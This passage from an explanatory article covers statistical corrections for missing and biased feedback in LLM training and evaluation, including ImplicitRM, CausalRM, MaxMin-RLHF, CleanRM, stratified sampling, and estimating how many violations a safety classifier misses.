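With only 50 negative ratings, though, the 30% has a standard error of about 6.5 points, and an error of that size in either direction moves the answer to about 43% or 56%. The equation also doesn't give a single answer if the judgement is equally common among satisfied and dissatisfied users. The shadow variable must distinguish the possible outcomes well enough to give one, a requirement statisticians call *completeness*. A yes-or-no judgement supplies too few equations to do that for a five-star rating.

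Chen and colleagues drop the completeness requirement and compute a range instead, from the lowest to the highest average compatible with both the ratings and the language model's assessments. In tests that combined real customer-service dialogues with simulated elements, these ranges were about 89% narrower than those calculated without the assessments. Their midpoints were about 41% closer to the truth than estimates from older methods.

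They also checked the main assumption and found that, once they knew a customer's actual rating, the language model's assessment added little or nothing to predictions of who would respond. The assumption could fail on another service if users who write angry messages are more likely to click than equally dissatisfied users who write politely, and the language model reacts to the anger. The assessment would then no longer be a valid shadow variable. The method also can't be used where a contract leaves no transcript to assess.

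### Reward models that allow for silence

Meta treated every message without a heart as one the user didn't love. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ImplicitRM, a method meant to avoid that mistake. It learns from actions such as copying an answer, and assumes that users copy an answer only if they liked it and are the kind of user who acts in that kind of situation. A user who does nothing may therefore be one who liked the answer but didn't act, one who disliked it but would have acted had they liked it, or one who disliked it and wouldn't have acted either way.

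The method trains two small networks on top of a frozen language model. One estimates y, the chance that the user liked the answer, and the other estimates t, the chance that they are inclined to act. In a silent case, the chance that the user liked the answer anyway is

w = y × (1 − t) / (1 − y × t)

If y is 60% and t is 90%, then w is 13%, because most people who liked the answer would have copied it. If t is 10%, w is 57%, and silence means very little. For an answer that somebody copied, w is 1. The reward network's loss is then

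−[ w × log(y) + (1 − w) × log(1 − y) ]

so a silent case counts partly as a good answer and partly as a bad one. The second network learns from a matching loss, and the two take turns: new estimates of y and t give new values of w, which give new estimates.

The table shows how much of the variation in the true labels each method explained (R²) on three public datasets.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
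|---|---|---|---|
| Treat silence as dislike | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Inverse weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Doubly robust | 0.103 | 0.231 | 0.501 |
| Best other method tested | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

Plain inverse weighting did worse than no correction on HelpSteer, and the doubly robust method did worse than no correction on two of the three datasets. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the methods having to treat a lack of feedback as dislike. Training a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with ImplicitRM's reward model raised its safety score on the WildGuardMix benchmark, as judged by another language model, to 0.883, compared with 0.765 with the uncorrected reward model.

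For these tests, the researchers took datasets with a label for every answer and simulated which good answers would prompt a user to act. They made the chance of acting depend on whether the answer was good, not on its topic. That departs from the method's assumption that satisfaction and acting are unrelated once the text is known. The simulation also leaves out the situation that caused trouble at Meta, where users rarely gave hearts to some kinds of message however much they liked them.

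A deeper reason to doubt that the method would cope with that situation is that clicks show only the product y × t. In the earlier example, users loved 60% of a chatbot's tax answers and left hearts on 0.05% of those they loved, so 0.03% of tax answers got a heart. The figure would be the same if users had loved 6% of the answers and left hearts on 0.5% of those. Once ImplicitRM's updates reached either explanation, they would leave it unchanged. Wang and colleagues' proof that their loss is unbiased assumes that the estimated probabilities are already correct. When the networks do separate y from t, the separation must come from their structure and starting point, or from patterns across different answers.

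The simulated users also gave feedback much more often than real ones. They took a recorded action on between 10% and 90% of the good answers. Meta's users gave hearts to about 0.1% of messages, so even if they loved only one message in ten, they gave hearts to just 1% of the messages they loved.

*CausalRM*, by Wang, Pan and colleagues from an overlapping team, addresses two problems. Some feedback is mistaken, so the method changes the loss to allow for users' errors. Users also respond more often to answers they feel strongly about, so it weights each recorded case by the inverse of its observation rate. The reported gains in later training are 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, both safety benchmarks. The weights can correct for strong feelings only as far as the prompt and answer predict them. If two users get the same answer to the same prompt and only the delighted one clicks,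 both have the same estimated rate, so the weights can't correct for the difference between them.

CausalRM reports its reward models' scores on the same three datasets as ImplicitRM. Those datasets contain labels but no record of who would have clicked, so these gains, too, are weak evidence about feedback from real users.

### A correction that removed a third of the error

A better test of weighting uses a case where researchers can measure the whole population for comparison. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) provides one. When researchers test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, some use only cases the model got right. Pan and Pan gave models arithmetic tasks with several linked steps, changed one intermediate value, and checked whether the models reached the new answer that followed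 from it. A program could calculate that answer for every task, including those the models had originally got wrong.

| Model | Tasks | Answered correctly | Responded properly to the change, all tasks | Responded properly, correct tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 200 | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% |
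| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 300 | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% |

Keeping only the correct answers raised all four figures, though only the last two increases were statistically significant on their own. The size of each increase follows from the bias identity, with "recorded" replaced by "answered correctly".

Models do better on tasks with fewer steps, both before and after the change, so the number of steps is an obvious trait to weight by. For GLM-5.3, weighting by it removed between 23% and 34% of the 7.4-point gap, depending on how the researchers estimated the rates, and left at least 4.9 points. Among tasks of the same length, those the model had solved still differed from those it hadn't in some way nobody had measured.

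An evaluator with only the correct cases would have had a plausible confounder, a standard correction and an estimate that moved in the right direction, but couldn't have known that most of the error remained. Pan and Pan could avoid this problem by testing every task, because their tasks were all arithmetic and a program could calculate the correct answers. This is seldom possible for ordinary questions. They also counted missing responses as failures, which enlarged the gaps somewhat.

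### Training for the worst-off group

Weighting gives each group influence in proportion to its share of users, so a group that makes up 1% of users still has only 1% of the influence. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu et al., 2024) proves that a single reward model must fall short for a group whose preferences are distinctive enough, and that the lower limit on this shortfall rises as the group's share of the feedback falls. In one experiment, most simulated raters preferred film reviews with positive sentiment and a minority preferred concise ones. A language model trained on a single reward wrote positive reviews but did not make them concise.

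Their remedy is to learn a separate reward model for each group and train the assistant to maximise

the lowest average reward in any group − β × KL(current assistant, reference model)

where β sets the strength of the usual penalty. Gains for a group that is already well served then count for nothing until the worst-served group catches up.

An older approach, group distributionally robust optimization, trains a single model and repeatedly raises the weight of groups with high losses. It needs a group label on every training case to calculate each group's loss. Chakraborty and colleagues instead infer the groups from the choices people make. Their algorithm starts with several reward models, estimates which one best explains each set of choices, refits the models accordingly, and repeats.

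A single choice is poor evidence of group membership. In the tenancy example, choosing the long answer is about 2.7 times as likely for a tenant as for anyone else. If the same person makes four such choices, the combined evidence is about 50 to 1, but the developer must be able to link those choices to that person. Inference can't discover a group that left no feedback. A developer who wants to check whether the inferred groups include, say, disabled users will still need labels.

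Comparisons between answers reveal only the differences between their reward scores, so they can't show which group is worst off. A developer has to choose a common zero for the groups' scores, perhaps the reference model's average answer, and that choice partly determines whom the training helps.

Some labels, such as language, app or account type, are easy to get, but others are legally sensitive. European data protection law prohibits processing data about ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias, but only where this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough. They must delete the data afterwards. A general assistant that answers questions about rent probably wouldn't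 count as high-risk, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems.

US employment law creates pressure in the opposite direction. Liu and colleagues explain in their work on algorithms that a selection procedure that disproportionately harms a protected group can be unlawful if an alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less harm. An employer can hardly look for that alternative without data on the groups. Some rules also restrict using protected traits as model inputs, so a company may need group labels to check its model but have to keep them out of the model itself.

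### Choosing whom to ask

The developer can avoid many of these assumptions by deciding which cases to record. The simplest step is to invite randomly chosen users to rate a conversation instead of waiting for volunteers. The developer then knows each user's chance of being invited, but users can still ignore the invitation, so the response rate matters more than the number of invitations.

Say a developer invites 1,000 users to rate a model, follows up persistently and gets 800 replies, 75% of them positive. Satisfaction among those invited must lie between 60% and 80%, even if the users who didn't reply were all dissatisfied or all satisfied. If the developer instead invites 100,000 users and 5% reply, again with 75% positive, satisfaction could be anywhere from 3.75% to 98.75%. The second survey has over six times as many ratings, but the developer can conclude almost nothing from it without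 assuming something about the users who didn't reply. Randomly varying the number of reminders would at least show whether reluctant users give different ratings from eager ones, as in Heckman's model.

A random sample will still contain few members of a small group, so the developer may want to set a minimum number of labels for each group. For a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, where uncertainty is greatest, the standard error for a group with n labels is 50 points divided by √n. If a group makes up 1% of conversations, a random sample of 10,000 labels will include about 100 from that group, for a standard error of about 5 points. To calculate the overall figure, the developer weights the small group's result by 1% and everyone else's by 99%, however many labels each received.

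| Labels for the small group | Labels for everyone else | Standard error, small group | Standard error, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9,900 | 5.0 points | 0.50 points |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 1.6 points | 0.52 points |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.7 points | 0.70 points |

Equal allocation makes the small group's estimate seven times as precise and the overall estimate somewhat less precise. The allocation in the middle row is probably better for most purposes, since it achieves much of the small group's improvement with almost no loss of precision in the overall estimate.

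The number of labels needed rises quickly with the number of groups. Fifty languages and three types of account make 150 combinations, and 1,000 labels for each would take 150,000. A developer can set minimums for the groups it has most reason to worry about and sample the rest randomly, but again somebody has to think of the right groups.

### Checking the labels

More labels won't help if the people who supply them can't see the fault. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, combine a large set of ordinary feedback with a few carefully checked labels. Let μ be the chance that a rater rejects a good answer and ν the chance that they approve a bad one. Ordinary feedback alone generally can't reveal these rates, but with them,

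true share of good answers = (share approved − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

Raters might approve 90% of an assistant's answers about rent law. If a housing lawyer audits the ratings and finds that the raters approve 95% of the good answers and 80% of the bad ones, then only two-thirds of the answers are good.

Training can use the same rates. The corrected loss for an approved answer is

[ (1 − ν) × loss if good − μ × loss if bad ] / (1 − μ − ν)

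and the loss for a rejected answer swaps the two roles. With the lawyer's figures, a rejection counts more than six times as much as an ordinary "bad" label, minus more than five times the loss for a "good" one. That is reasonable because a rater who rejects an answer about rent law has probably noticed something the others missed. Averaged over raters' mistakes, the corrected loss equals the loss that perfect labels would have given.

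Like inverse weighting, this correction divides by a number that can be small. If raters actually approve 85% of the bad answers instead of 80%, the true share of good answers is 50%. If they approve 75% of the bad answers, the true share of good answers is 75%. Measuring the approval rate for bad answers to within five points at 95% confidence takes about 250 bad answers, each checked by someone competent.

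The rates also vary between subjects, so Pan and colleagues estimate them separately for each answer by matching ordinary cases to checked cases with similar text and labels. In their experiments, this worked better than other methods of handling noisy feedback. But the checked cases have to cover the relevant subjects, because a lawyer's audit of rent answers wouldn't show how often raters approve bad medical advice.

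### Reading what nobody flagged

Correcting monitoring logs requires a different kind of random sample, drawn from the conversations the classifier didn't flag, because those contain the violations it missed. In the earlier example with two languages, missed violations made up 0.07% of the unflagged conversations in language B. A reviewer would have to read an average of about 14,300 randomly chosen unflagged conversations (10 ÷ 0.0007) to find ten. At a minute each, that is roughly six weeks' work for one person.

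Ten violations give only a rough estimate. At 95% confidence, the classifier missed between about 170 and 640 violations, which puts its catch rate between 19% and 47%. Even 47% is far below the 100% that the reviewed cases seemed to show, and low enough to justify work on a better classifier.

Random reading also requires people to open about 14,290 harmless private conversations, so a company has reason to sample more efficiently. It could use the classifier's own scores. Suppose the highest-scoring tenth of unflagged conversations contains 280 of the 350 missed violations. Reviewers would then find ten after reading about 1,800 conversations in that tenth. They could read another 1,800 at random from the remaining nine-tenths, where violations are much rarer. Each violation found in the highest-scoring tenth would count as 28, and each one found in the rest as 250.

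This samples some conversations nine times as heavily as others, and equal allocation labels the 1% group at 99 times everyone else's rate. Neither does much harm, because the developer chose the rates, knows them exactly and set none to zero. The weights correct the imbalance but leave some extra random error, which the developer can calculate in advance.

Reading the low-scoring conversations will be hard to justify in a budget meeting, since reviewers will most likely find no violation in any given one. But if reviewers skipped them, the estimate would miss the other 70 violations, and no weighting could correct for that.
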